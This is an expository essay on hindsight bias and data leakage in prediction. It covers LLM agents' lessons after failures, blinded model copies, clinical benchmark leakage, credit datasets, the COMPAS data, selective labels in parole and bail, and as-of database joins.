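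The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs with that lesson and in 0.4% with an irrelevant note in its place, although the record and the reported failure were the same in both cases. The lesson added nothing to the record's evidence about the tools. Nakayashiki had also set the numbers so that the better tool would remain the better choice after any single failure.

Hedden's point applies here too. In half the situations, the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, so there was nothing to learn from another one. In those situations, the lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the record did not say this, so a failure might have meant that the tool had broken, and the lesson raised the rate by about 18 points. Most of the effect therefore came from situations where switching tools was at least arguably reasonable, but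 the 4-point increase was clearly an error.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time. In one lesson, Opus wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong". Good luck did almost no harm. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it in 0.4% of runs with the resulting lesson and 0.3% without it. People seem more easily misled by good luck. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 2024), 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians were more willing to continue a dubious treatment after a slight improvement that could have been a coincidence. Unlike the models, they had no record of hundreds of earlier results to consult.

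Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first was to instruct the model writing the lesson to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, which lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second was to replace the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one that also let the model answer that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. The original instruction for failures was to work out why the run failed, which presupposes that something was wrong with the run, though Nakayashiki did not test whether this caused the effect. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. We also don't know whether they would stop an agent from learning that a tool really has broken.

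### Asking a copy that does not know

Unlike a juror, a model can put the same question to a copy of itself that has never seen the outcome. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on race and gender. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how far each answer moved from the model's answer when the text did not mention race or gender. The table gives the average distance in log-odds, where a distance of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

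| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| The original and a redacted version, with an instruction to use only the latter | 7.25 | 3.81 |

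Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. A test of group averages alone would have missed this, because the instructions mostly reduced the average advantage of one group over another. Asking the model to answer as if it did not know, as Fischhoff asked people to do in his second experiment, worked worst.

When Christian and Mazor instead gave each model the answer from a blinded copy of itself, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than with no intervention, and no longer significantly favoured any group. The models were worse at consulting a copy themselves. Given a tool for doing so and told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool only 24% of the time, and a third of its messages to the copy revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. In a second test, on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed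 the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. It is safer for the developer to write the redacted request and to record the copy's answer before the main model can overrule it.

Christian and Mazor did not test their method on outcomes, but it should work for a parole review if the copy lacks the outcome. Blinding cannot help with an outcome that the model remembers from training. The file must also contain no traces of what happened later, and deleting the obvious words may not remove them all.

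*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examined tests of medical AI built from old hospital records. Four models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 emergency patients. They got 25.4% right when given information recorded on arrival and the patients' earlier medical history, 39.7% when given a summary of the kind used in such tests, which another model had written from the completed record, and 45.3% when given the history in the hospital's discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts left these gaps unchanged. The later texts still contained words such as "melena", a sign of bleeding in the gut, and nobody can tell whether the patient reported it on arrival or the writer included it because the diagnosis was known. The arrival records also lack the doctor's first interview with the patient, so the gaps are an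 upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

Choosing which facts to include can reveal the outcome of a case, even if the outcome itself is left out. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), GPT-5.5 diagnosed 181 patients by asking for evidence step by step, and it was right 33.1% of the time after three requests. When the model first read the completed case, without the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts, a fresh session given those facts was right 73.5% of the time. Some of the step-by-step requests had produced nothing new, but with equal numbers of facts the figure was still 63.0%. Suppose a parolee commits a burglary, and a copy of the model that hasn't been told about it reviews the parole decision. That copy should receive the file as it stood on the day of the vote, rather than a summary written after the burglary with the burglary removed.

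## Input data that reveal the outcome (target leakage)

A column of numbers can reveal an outcome as easily as a summary written afterwards. A bank's records of old loans usually include what happened after it lent the money, such as payments received and sums recovered from defaulters. Training a model on one of those columns causes target leakage. The model does very well in testing but fails on new applicants, for whom the column is still empty.

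*Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Shachar Kaufman, Saharon Rosset and colleagues, gives the standard definition of leakage, which is the introduction of information about the target (the outcome to be predicted) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". For predictions about the future, the paper adds a "no time machine" requirement, which rules out inputs from the future. Some of its evidence comes from public competitions, including a 2011 contest to predict links in an anonymised social network. A team that included the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan won that contest by working out who the users were.

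### A thousand loans

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 loans, 100 of which ended in default. One column gives the amount the bank recovered after a default. It has an entry for 80 of the defaulted loans and is blank for all the others. A model that flags every loan with an entry catches 80% of the defaults in testing and never flags a borrower who repaid. When someone applies for a loan, the column is always blank because they haven't borrowed anything yet, so the model flags no one and catches none of the defaults. Its accuracy falls from 98% in testing to 90% in use, which is the same as approving every applicant.

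Adding legitimate inputs, such as income and existing debts, may not fix the model. If it first splits the loans by whether the recovery column has an entry, it will learn everything else from the 920 loans without one, only 20 of which defaulted. New applicants have no entry either, so the model starts from a risk of about 2% when the true figure is 10%. It also has only 20 defaults from which to learn how income relates to risk, so the bank would have done better to delete the column.

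It is tempting to look for leaks by checking how well each column predicts the outcome on its own. Let c be the share of defaulters who have an entry in a column that is blank for all other borrowers. A defaulter with an entry ranks above every borrower who repaid, and a defaulter without one ties with them. Since ties count half,

AUC = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

The recovery column has c = 0.8, so its AUC is 0.90. If the bank investigates only columns with an AUC above 0.95, it will miss this one and any such column that covers less than 90% of defaulters. Columns can also leak jointly. Two columns that each cover a different half of the defaulters have an AUC of only 0.75 each, but a model that has both can rank every loan perfectly.

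### The PaMIR audit

An earlier version of PaMIR, by Liashkov and colleagues, used that kind of threshold, dropping any column with an AUC above 0.95. The October 2026 release combines 19 public datasets covering 1.24 million loans, firms and card accounts. On one of these, the Bondora loan book, the earlier rule would have caught one of the 31 columns containing data from after the decision. As the first section mentioned, the other 30 together predict default perfectly.

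PaMIR now removes columns based on what they mean. For each one, its developers ask whether anyone could have known the value when the lender scored the application. The 31 Bondora columns all fail this test, but Bondora's own estimates of the probability of default and the likely loss pass, because Bondora made them when it issued the loan. A column that predicts well is acceptable if its value was available when the application was scored.

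Asking what a column means can also miss leakage, as a set of 2,102 loans backed by the US Small Business Administration shows. One column is the loan's term in months, which should pass because any lender knows the term when it makes the loan. But for loans that failed, the column apparently holds the number of months they lasted, while loans that ran their full course had terms in whole years. Among loans whose recorded term is a multiple of 12, 3.6% defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the others. The term alone has an AUC of 0.881 and the multiple-of-12 test has an AUC of 0.932, so the old threshold would have missed both. Liashkov and colleagues dropped the term and two columns calculated from it.

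In another dataset, a score was missing for every defaulter and for nobody else, so the blanks revealed the outcome. An analyst who examined only the recorded scores might not notice the problem. Liashkov and colleagues rejected the whole dataset.

They turned what they had learned into eight automatic checks, or guards:

| What the guard examines | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Each numeric column | AUC between 0.05 and 0.95 |
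| Order of rows in the file | Correlation with default below 0.1 |
| Columns known only after the decision | None left in the table |
| Identifiers | No column with a different value in every row |
| Divisibility by 12, 6 or 10 | AUC below 0.65 |
| Blanks | AUC of "is this blank?" below 0.80 |
| Categories | No category of 30 or more rows that is at least 90% defaults and holds at least half of all defaults |
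| The original file, before any column is dropped | The same check on categories, but with a warning instead of a failure |

A guard that never goes off may be broken, so each guard has a test that recreates the leak it was written to catch and confirms that the guard detects it. Each guard is also tested on a harmless case, which it must let through.

The guards can still miss leaks. By the formula above, a field that is blank for just under 60% of defaulters and for no one else would pass the guard on blanks. The guards also run automatically on only the seven of 19 datasets that PaMIR's test system downloads, and contributors have to check the others on their own machines. All the authors work for zypl.ai, a company that develops generators of synthetic credit data, which PaMIR has tools to evaluate. They disclose this conflict of interest, and it seems a minor concern for the leakage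 results, since anyone can download the same files and repeat the calculations.

An implausibly good score for the whole model may be a better sign of leakage than the score of any single column. The analyst removes the column the model relies on most, refits the model, and repeats this until the results are believable. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* (2016) describes someone who needed seven such passes on some problems, because each time the best variable turned out to be a leak. The analyst has to know what a believable result would be, which isn't hard in lending, where an AUC of 1.000 for predicting default is clearly unrealistic.

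### Known to whom, and early enough to help?

Whether a column was available in time can depend on who is deciding. Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, gave each loan a grade from A to G to help investors choose which to fund. Many researchers have built default models from its published loan records. In *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment*, Namvar, Siami and colleagues (2018) listed the columns they considered leaks. Most are obvious, such as recoveries, late fees received and the date of the last payment. But the list also includes the grade and the interest rate, which had the highest correlations with the outcome of any they examined.

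Namvar and colleagues' exclusion of the grade looks too strict, because they were building a tool for investors, who see the grade before putting in any money. Excluding it would make sense if Lending Club wanted a new model to replace its grading system, since that model would have to work without the old grade. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, dropped the columns recorded after a loan was issued and kept the grade. The choice of which columns to exclude greatly affects how much data is left. *A comparative study on machine learning models combining with outlier detection* (2021) started with 151 Lending Club columns and kept only the 24 that an investor could have known before funding the loan.

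In medicine, an input can be available in time and still spoil the prediction. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, discusses a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the prescription comes too late to be much use. A check of dates would not catch this problem, because the prescription was already on record when the model ran.

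*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) considers the "no time machine" rule too simple for clinical models and asks developers to also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. For example, a model that scores patients every hour can legitimately use a prescription written at noon in its one o'clock prediction, but whether that prediction is useful depends on what the doctor still has to decide.

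*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Sayash Kapoor and the contest winner, Narayanan, includes such cases in its classification of leakage. The classification covers every stage of a project, including test data that mix with training data and test cases from the wrong period. Illegitimate inputs are a separate category, and the paper's example is a model that predicts high blood pressure partly from whether the patient takes drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this category further, because telling a legitimate input from an illegitimate one takes knowledge of the field. They ask researchers to justify each input instead.

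Classifications use different names for these leaks. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for biomedical research, separates look-ahead, such as using a later laboratory test, from target leakage, in which an input carries direct information about how the outcome was defined. The recovery column would count as both. Sasse and colleagues call the kind of leak in the recovery column feature-to-target leakage, and reserve "target leakage" for methods that require the true outcome to make a prediction. For example, some software that makes brain scans from different hospitals comparable can be set to preserve differences related to the diagnosis, but it then requires every new patient's diagnosis.

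### Profiles collected after the hire

Employers can easily make the same mistake when they train a hiring model on past hires. Suppose a company wants to predict which applicants will stay for at least two years. In 2026, it looks up the online professional profiles of everyone it hired in 2022. By then, the people who left list a different employer, so the model learns that listing another current employer predicts leaving early. Most new applicants still work for another employer, so the model may well reject the people the company wants to recruit.

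Sasse and colleagues describe a close parallel in radiology. Experts label scans as healthy or diseased, and as they do so they note the size and position of anything abnormal. A model trained on both the scans and the notes will score well in testing. But the model is meant to spare experts from examining each scan, so there are no notes for new patients. Similarly, in hiring, a manager's comments from the first performance review help predict how long someone will stay, but they don't exist when that person is still an applicant.

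Putting a date on every record helps only if the analyst uses the dates early enough. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting how students will do from their activity in online courses, expresses the rule as an order of operations:

x = φ(F(R))

Here R is everything recorded about a person, F removes all records from after the cutoff, and φ turns what is left into inputs for the model. Applying φ before F lets later information through. For example, if a personnel system first counts all the training courses an employee has ever taken and records the total under the date of hire, the filter will keep that total even though it depends on how long the employee stayed.

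### Text written after the outcome

Target leakage is harder to find in free text than in a table. A reviewer can at least check a table column by column, but a single sentence of text may mix what the writer knew at the time with what became known later.

The comparison of arrival records with later texts in the previous section was one part of HindAudit, a November 2026 study in which Zhu and colleagues drew on 27,489 emergency admissions in an American hospital database. They separated three channels through which tests built from such records might reveal the final diagnosis to a model:

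- The model asks for an examination that the real patient never had, and a simulator that has been given the diagnosis invents the result.
- The simulator also reads the hospital's later account of the case, whether or not it has the diagnosis.
- The model itself reads a description of the patient that somebody wrote after the diagnosis.

The first channel, giving the simulator the diagnosis, mattered least, although people who build these tests have worried about it most. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on real laboratory results and checked how often they could recover the diagnosis from simulated ones. Their success rose by at most 1.4 percentage points when the simulator had been given the diagnosis. The later account of the case had a small but consistent effect. Simulated results never revealed more about the diagnosis than real ones did, but a small exploratory analysis suggests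 that they may still raise the scores of models that rely heavily on laboratory tests.

The third channel was far larger and accounts for the rise in correct diagnoses from 25.4% with arrival records to 39.7% or 45.3% with the later texts. In a separate comparison, a simple word-counting classifier identified the diagnosis from the discharge history in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a classifier given all the patient's real examination results instead.

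The usual precaution is to reject descriptions that name the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues wrote descriptions in the standard way and applied such a filter, which rejected 34.6% of them. Of those that passed, 46.9% still contained a word from the diagnosis. Deleting these words lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on every kind of text, including the arrival records, so the gap did not change. The researchers then also removed words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history. The word-counting classifier still got 49.9% right, 14 points more than it got from the patient's main complaint.

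Replacing the names with a placeholder made the leakage worse. The classifier's accuracy on the summaries rose from 49.1% to 52.5% because the placeholder was itself a clue. The blank scores in the rejected loan dataset were a clue in the same way.

The gap held up when Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients from the same database, using a rule for success fixed in advance. There, the later texts added 11.1 and 18.1 points. Style is not the main cause, since rewriting the arrival record as a narrative added only 1.5 points. The size of the gap does depend on how the question is worded. Rewording it cut one model's gain from the discharge history from 20.7 points to 7.1. The study tested only open models from 2024, so the gap may be different for today's best models.

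The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight because the arrival records lack the doctor's first interview with the patient and the patient's list of medicines. However, Zhu and colleagues took the patient's earlier medical history from the discharge summary, so some hindsight may have got into the early version as well, which would make the gap too small.

How much leakage matters depends on what the test is for. Six models that could order examinations before deciding scored an average of 7.2 points higher when given the later summary and 12.5 points higher when given the discharge history, but their ranking barely changed. A hospital could probably still use the scores to choose between two models, but could not rely on them to decide whether either was good enough to use.

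Zhu and colleagues studied only hospital records, so applying their findings to parole and personnel files is an inference. Suppose a parole officer writes in April that a man missed an appointment because of a bus strike. In September the police arrest him, and the officer's summary for the board says that he began missing appointments in the spring, without mentioning the strike. Both statements are true, but the officer chose the second wording after learning of the arrest. A model trained on such summaries to predict reoffending would learn to recognise how officers describe people who have already been arrested. A personnel file that a manager puts together before a dismissal probably has the same fault.

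Deleting words such as "arrest" or "dismissed" is unlikely to be enough, judging by the hospital results. It is safer to use each note as first written, with its date, and to leave out summaries written after the outcome. If only later summaries survive, a developer can follow Zhu and colleagues' recommendation for medicine and publish the model's accuracy on early records beside its accuracy on the full file. The difference will again be an upper limit on the effect of leakage, because the officer may have learned things before the arrest and written them down only afterwards. The problem could be milder in parole than in medicine if officers keep dated logs of each contact.

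### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan have made the broadest attempt to count cases of leakage. Their original survey found it in 17 fields of research, and by 2024 the list they maintain had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. These figures cover every kind of leakage, including simple mixing of training and test data, so target leakage accounts for only part of them. They also don't give a rate, because the list contains only papers in which somebody looked for an error and found one, and nobody knows how many other papers have similar errors.

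Namvar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that few studies using the Lending Club credit data had accounted for the columns that leak the outcome. In 2026, Liashkov and colleagues rejected seven of the 26 candidate datasets for PaMIR. Two of the seven had an input that revealed the outcome, and in a third, a set of home-equity loans called HMEQ, the outcomes had been generated by a rule. HMEQ was also used in a 2026 comparison of credit models and in BeyondArena, a general collection of machine-learning tests. BeyondArena's curators removed it in September 2026 after finding that quirks in number formatting and in the pattern of missing values could separate defaulters from other borrowers with an AUC of 0.953.

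## Outcome windows and samples chosen with later knowledge

The outcome a model learns to predict also has an availability time. Suppose the bank trains a new scoring model on 3 March 2025 to predict default within 24 months. Someone who borrowed in June 2024 may have made every payment so far, but nobody can label that loan "no default" until June 2026. The bank may train only on loans issued by 3 March 2023, because their 24 months are over.

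Some models also have a gap between the last input and the outcome window. In *Transforming Credit Risk Analysis*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) predicted defaults on existing American mortgages from 19-month stretches of repayment records.

| Months | Name | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Observation period | The model's inputs |
| 15–16 | Gap | None |
| 17–19 | Outcome window | The label: did the borrower fall at least three months behind? |

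The sample included only borrowers who were never behind on payments in the first 14 months, so nobody could be three months behind before month 17. Without this restriction, the model could have scored well just by flagging borrowers who had already missed two payments.

If the inputs end on date s, the gap lasts g and the outcome window lasts w, a model dated t may learn from a case only if

s + g + w ≤ t

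For these mortgages, the inputs must end at least five months before t. The bank's loans have no gap, so the wait is 24 months.

### Failures become known before successes

The rule uses the date the window closes, even for cases whose outcome was known earlier. A default is known when it happens, but a loan can't be labeled as not defaulted until the window closes. If the analyst admits each label as soon as it is available, a loan made in June 2024 that has already defaulted is included, while one made the same day and still in good standing is not.

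Suppose a parole board has followed 1,000 released prisoners for two full years, and 360 of them reoffended, a rate of 36%. An analyst then adds 200 people released more recently, who are in the file only because they have already reoffended. The rate rises to 560 out of 1,200, or 46.7%. The sample is now biased because it leaves out people who were released at the same time as those 200 but have not reoffended. All 200 labels are correct, and this isn't look-ahead, because they were all available on the analyst's date.

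Adding those people as non-reoffenders would cause the opposite error. If the 200 came from a group of 800 recent releases, counting the other 600 as non-reoffenders would give 560 out of 1,800, or 31.1%, but some of the 600 will still reoffend before their two years are up.

### The COMPAS data

ProPublica made the first of these mistakes in its COMPAS dataset, which became one of the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use. In 2016, ProPublica published the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and their later arrests through March 2016. Its file on reoffending within two years included everyone it could observe for two years, and anyone who reoffended within two years, even if it could observe them for less time.

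Nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have had two years of follow-up in ProPublica's data. But *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found 998 people in the file who were scored after that date, all of them reoffenders. Barenstein removed them and recalculated the main results, counting medium and high scores together as "high", as ProPublica had done.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected |
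|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Of those with a high score, reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Of those with a low score, did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| Of non-reoffenders, had a high score | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Of reoffenders, had a low score | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The correction does not change ProPublica's best-known finding, that among people who did not reoffend, 44.8% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high score, because ProPublica had selected the non-reoffenders properly. The last row barely changes because the 998 extra reoffenders had nearly the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. The error did overstate how far a court could trust a high score, since about half of the people with high scores reoffended, rather than three in five.

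Tabulating the outcome by starting date makes the mistake easy to see. Among people in the file who started in each quarter up to March 2014, between 35% and 38% reoffended. The figure was 99% for the next quarter and 100% after that. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, did not notice the mistake when it used the same file in its reply to ProPublica.

Barenstein also used survival analysis, which can keep recent cases because it counts each person for as long as they were followed. At each point in time, it calculates the share who reoffend among those still under observation, and it combines these shares into a curve. On the full set of 10,331 people, this gave a two-year reoffending rate of 34%. The method assumes that people whose follow-up ends early would have gone on to behave like those observed for longer.

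Researchers still use the uncorrected file, although the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) drew attention to Barenstein's finding. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests methods on a COMPAS sample in which 47.1% reoffended, while Barenstein's corrected rates would give about 38% for the same mix of black and white defendants. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) uses all 7,214 people but ranks them by risk score, which doesn't require data on reoffending. It also uses their ages, which ProPublica calculated as of April 2016 instead of the day each person was scored.

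Some researchers include early failures on purpose. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built new models for RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Its label is a return to prison within five years.

| Year of release | Use | People | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Training | 8,177 | 44% |
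| 2015–2018, known reoffenders only | Training | 1,958 | 100% |
| 2019 | Test | 1,881 | 29% |

About 55% of the training cases were therefore reoffenders, nearly twice the share in the test year. Singh and Castillo say that leaving out the 1,958 lowered accuracy, but they don't give the figures. This is plausible, because recent failures can show how risk is changing. But one of their models wrongly flagged 26% of non-reoffenders in the training data and 47% in the test year. They got better results by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of 78 similar models produced, and they think this worked partly because the training data lacked recent successes. Anyone who trains a model on such data should at least correct its probabilities on a complete group before using them.

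### Random and chronological splits

Developers often randomly split cases into training and test data. Suppose a factory closes in June 2024 and many of its workers stop repaying their loans. A random split puts some of those workers in the training data and some in the test data. The model learns from the first group that this factory's workers default, and correctly predicts default for the second group. A lender deciding in May could not have known about the closure.

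A chronological split prevents this by training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random and chronological splits for three models that predict clicks. With one starting date, AUC was about 0.014 higher with the random split than in a test on the next day. With another, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction. A single chronological test may therefore miss the problem, so it is better to repeat the test from several dates.

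A gap between the two scores can have causes other than time. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts how soon programmers will delete a line of code. Its concordance, which measures how often it ranks cases in the right order, was 0.83 when the data was split by file, about 0.75 when all the lines a programmer had added in one batch were kept on the same side of the split, and 0.72 in a test forward in time. Most of the inflation therefore came from having lines from the same batch on both sides, and only a little from knowledge of the future. Yang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by keeping each borrower on one side, but they split at random, so their model could learn from months later than those it was tested on.

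Forward tests can also exaggerate the effect of time, because the earliest rounds have less training data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) therefore compares each forward test with a random split of the same size.

Splitting the data by loan date is not enough if the outcomes arrive later, as the PaMIR developers warned. But leaving out every loan whose outcome window is still open is a problem when lending conditions change quickly, because the model then has no data on how the most recent borrowers behave.

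In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on Lending Club loans from 2007–2016, validated it on loans from 2017 and tested it on loans from 2018, using only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off. That left 169,300 loans from 2017, of which 23.1% had defaulted, but only 56,311 from 2018, of which 15.8% had defaulted. Most of the 2018 loans were probably still running when Lending Club released the data. Borrowers had repaid the finished ones early or defaulted on them quickly, so those loans are a poor guide to how the model would perform on all 2018 applicants. Splitting the data by date doesn't fix this problem; Tiwari would have needed to follow every loan for the same length of time.

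### Cases that have disappeared

Survivorship bias arises when a case has to last until some later date to enter the sample. Suppose a company hired 100 people in 2022, and its personnel system in 2026 holds only the 60 who are still there. Of these, 48 have a degree, so the company concludes that graduates tend to stay. But if 32 of the 40 who left also had degrees, graduates make up 80% of both groups, and having a degree doesn't predict who stays. A backtest on the companies in today's stock index has the same fault, because it leaves out companies that collapsed or shrank.

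A time filter fixes this if it applies to the list of cases as well as to their contents. The analyst starts with everyone who was on the list at the decision date and follows each of them forward. If the company has deleted the records of people who left, no filter can recover those records.

Barenstein points out that ProPublica relied on Florida records, and that he does not know what happens to people who move to another state or die. If they stay in the data as non-reoffenders, the measured reoffending rate is too low. Correcting it would require the date each person moved or died, so that a survival analysis could stop counting them from then on.

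### People who were never lent to, hired or released

A time filter cannot help when the outcome never occurs. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects employers, who see job performance only for the people they hire, and parole boards, who see conduct after release only for the people they release.

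In bail data, a missing outcome can look like a real one. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania, where the label was whether the defendant failed to appear in court. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, because they were in jail. A model trained on those labels as if they were observed outcomes may learn that the defendants whom judges considered riskiest are the safest to release.

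Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling these cases, including keeping the labels, counting every detained defendant as a failure, dropping them, and copying the outcomes of similar defendants who got bail. The choice changed the predicted risks considerably, sometimes more than changing the type of model did. But on defendants with known outcomes, all the versions scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. Testing on released defendants therefore gives almost no help in deciding which version is right about the detained ones.

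If several judges handle similar cases, researchers can train a model on the people whom strict judges released and test it on the larger group whom lenient judges released. This test provides no evidence about people whom even the most lenient judge would detain. When judges also see information that isn't in the file, researchers can often only calculate bounds on a model's accuracy, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows.

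Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, had more data because most prisoners are eventually released even if the board refuses them parole. They trained a model on 4,168 men whom New York's parole board released between 2012 and 2015. The label was whether a man was arrested within three years, and the arrest records ran to February 2019, so the full three years had passed for every man. The 91 inputs described each man at the time of his hearing, including his age, sentence, time in prison and earlier arrests. The board also had letters of support, release plans and an interview, any of which might have given it good reason to refuse someone who looked safe on those inputs.

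They looked for signs of such hidden reasons in three ways:

- They predicted how likely the board was to release each of 3,642 men whom it had refused and later heard again. The average prediction was 20%, and the board released 24% at the second hearing. Lasting hidden reasons for refusal would have made the second figure lower.
- They followed 6,784 men whom the board had refused and who left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted a violent felony arrest for 9%, and the true figure was 11.7%. Its predictions for arrests of any kind were accurate.
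- They used a jump in the release rate to 31% in 2017, which let out people whom the board would earlier have kept in. Within a year, 17.6% had been arrested, against a prediction of 15%.

The men the board refused were therefore somewhat riskier than they looked in the data. To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus assumed that these men's true risk was twice the model's estimate. Even then, they calculated that the board could have released 49% of prisoners instead of 20% without raising the arrest rate among those released. Releasing more people at the same arrest rate would still have meant more arrests during those years. By releasing the same number of people but choosing those at lowest risk, the board could have cut the three-year arrest rate from 33% to 17%.

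The assumption of doubled risk is well supported only for the men who left when their sentences expired, and they are fewer than half of those the board refused. The board is also allowed to consider the seriousness of the crime, so releasing a riskier man isn't necessarily a mistake under the law.

The board could not have used this model either. Laqueur and Copus tested it on random subsets, so its prediction for a hearing in 2013 draws on arrests as late as 2018. With a three-year window, a model for a hearing in 2014 could have learned only from people released by 2011, but the study's data begin in 2012. The result shows that the prisoners' records contained useful information about risk, but a fair test of what the board could have predicted at the time would need a model trained on earlier releases.

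## Storing and joining data as they stood on a date, and checking the pipeline

A lender can choose the right loans and label them correctly but still attach the wrong inputs to them. Most databases overwrite a record when it changes, so a query about last year returns the records as they stand today. To rebuild what the lender knew on 3 March 2025, the database must keep every version of a record with the date it arrived, and the query must select the latest version that had arrived by then.

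### Tables with two clocks

*Temporal Tables*, in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, distinguishes two histories that a table can keep. Application time is when a fact was true in the world, and system time is when the database contained it. A table with both is bitemporal. Application time is the same as reference time. System time is close to availability time, but it records when a row arrived in one particular table, and the decision-maker may be reading a different one.

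The manual's example of application time is a product that cost 5.00 from January 2020 and 8.00 from January 2022. If a clerk entered the price rise three weeks late, a table with only application time would look the same as if the clerk had entered it on time. Nobody could tell from the table that a query on 10 January 2022 would have returned 5.00.

*Temporal Features in SQL:2011* (Kulkarni and Michels, 2012) describes how the 2011 standard for SQL, the usual language for database queries, added support for tracking both when a fact was true and when the database recorded it. In a system-versioned table, the database itself records the start and end of the period when each row was current. A correction ends the old row's period instead of deleting the row, so users can query the table as it stood on any past date.

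According to Modern SQL's *from … for system_time …*, SQL Server, MariaDB and Db2 can run such queries with small deviations from the standard, while MySQL, SQLite and PostgreSQL cannot. The PostgreSQL manual suggests imitating system time with triggers, small programs that run whenever a row changes. Both built-in system time and triggers record history only from the day someone turns them on.

Now take the card payment that our loan applicant seemed to miss on 20 February. It reaches the credit bureau on 10 March, and our bank on 14 March with the bureau's monthly file. On 2 April, the bureau corrects the record, because the card company had credited the payment to somebody else's account. Later that year, the applicant really does stop paying. Leaving out the months in between, the records look like this, with all dates in 2025:

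| Payment due | Status | In the bureau's records from | Until | In our bank's copy from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Paid | 10 February | (still there) | 14 February |
| 20 February | Missed | 10 March | 2 April | 14 March |
| 20 February | Paid | 2 April | (still there) | 14 April |
| 20 November | Missed, fourth in a row | 10 December | (still there) | 14 December |

The bureau's dates show when the data became available to the bureau. They would be wrong for a loan that our bank decided on 12 March, because the file did not reach the bank until two days later.

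### The as-of join

A training set needs one row for each past decision, with the inputs as they stood on that decision's date. Matching dates exactly would find almost nothing, since few people apply for a loan on the day a bureau file arrives. An as-of join takes the latest value available by then:

```
for each decision d:
    rows = card records for d.person
    keep rows where bank_received <= d.decision_date
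    if no rows are left: return "missing"
    keep rows with the latest payment_due
    return the row with the latest bank_received
```

For the decision on 3 March, the first filter leaves only the January payment, so the join returns "paid". For a decision on 20 March, it returns the February payment as missed. That record was wrong, but it is what the bank would have seen. For a decision on 1 May, two rows describe the February payment, and the last line picks the corrected one.

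The last two lines have to run in that order, because a join that took the row with the latest arrival date could return an old payment in place of a newer one. If the bureau had corrected January's record in April, a lender deciding in May would get January's status instead of February's.

Here is what different joins return for the decision on 3 March:

| Join | When the analyst runs it | Result |
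|---|---|---|
| On availability time | Any date | January payment: paid |
| On reference time | 20 March 2025 | February payment: missed |
| On reference time | December 2026 | February payment: paid |
| To today's table, which keeps only the newest row | December 2026 | November payment: missed, fourth in a row |

Joining to today's table causes target leakage, because whatever stopped the applicant from paying the card probably stopped the loan repayments too. The error in the join on reference time is easier to miss. By December 2026 that join gives "paid", the same status as the correct join, so an analyst who spot-checked this applicant would find nothing wrong.

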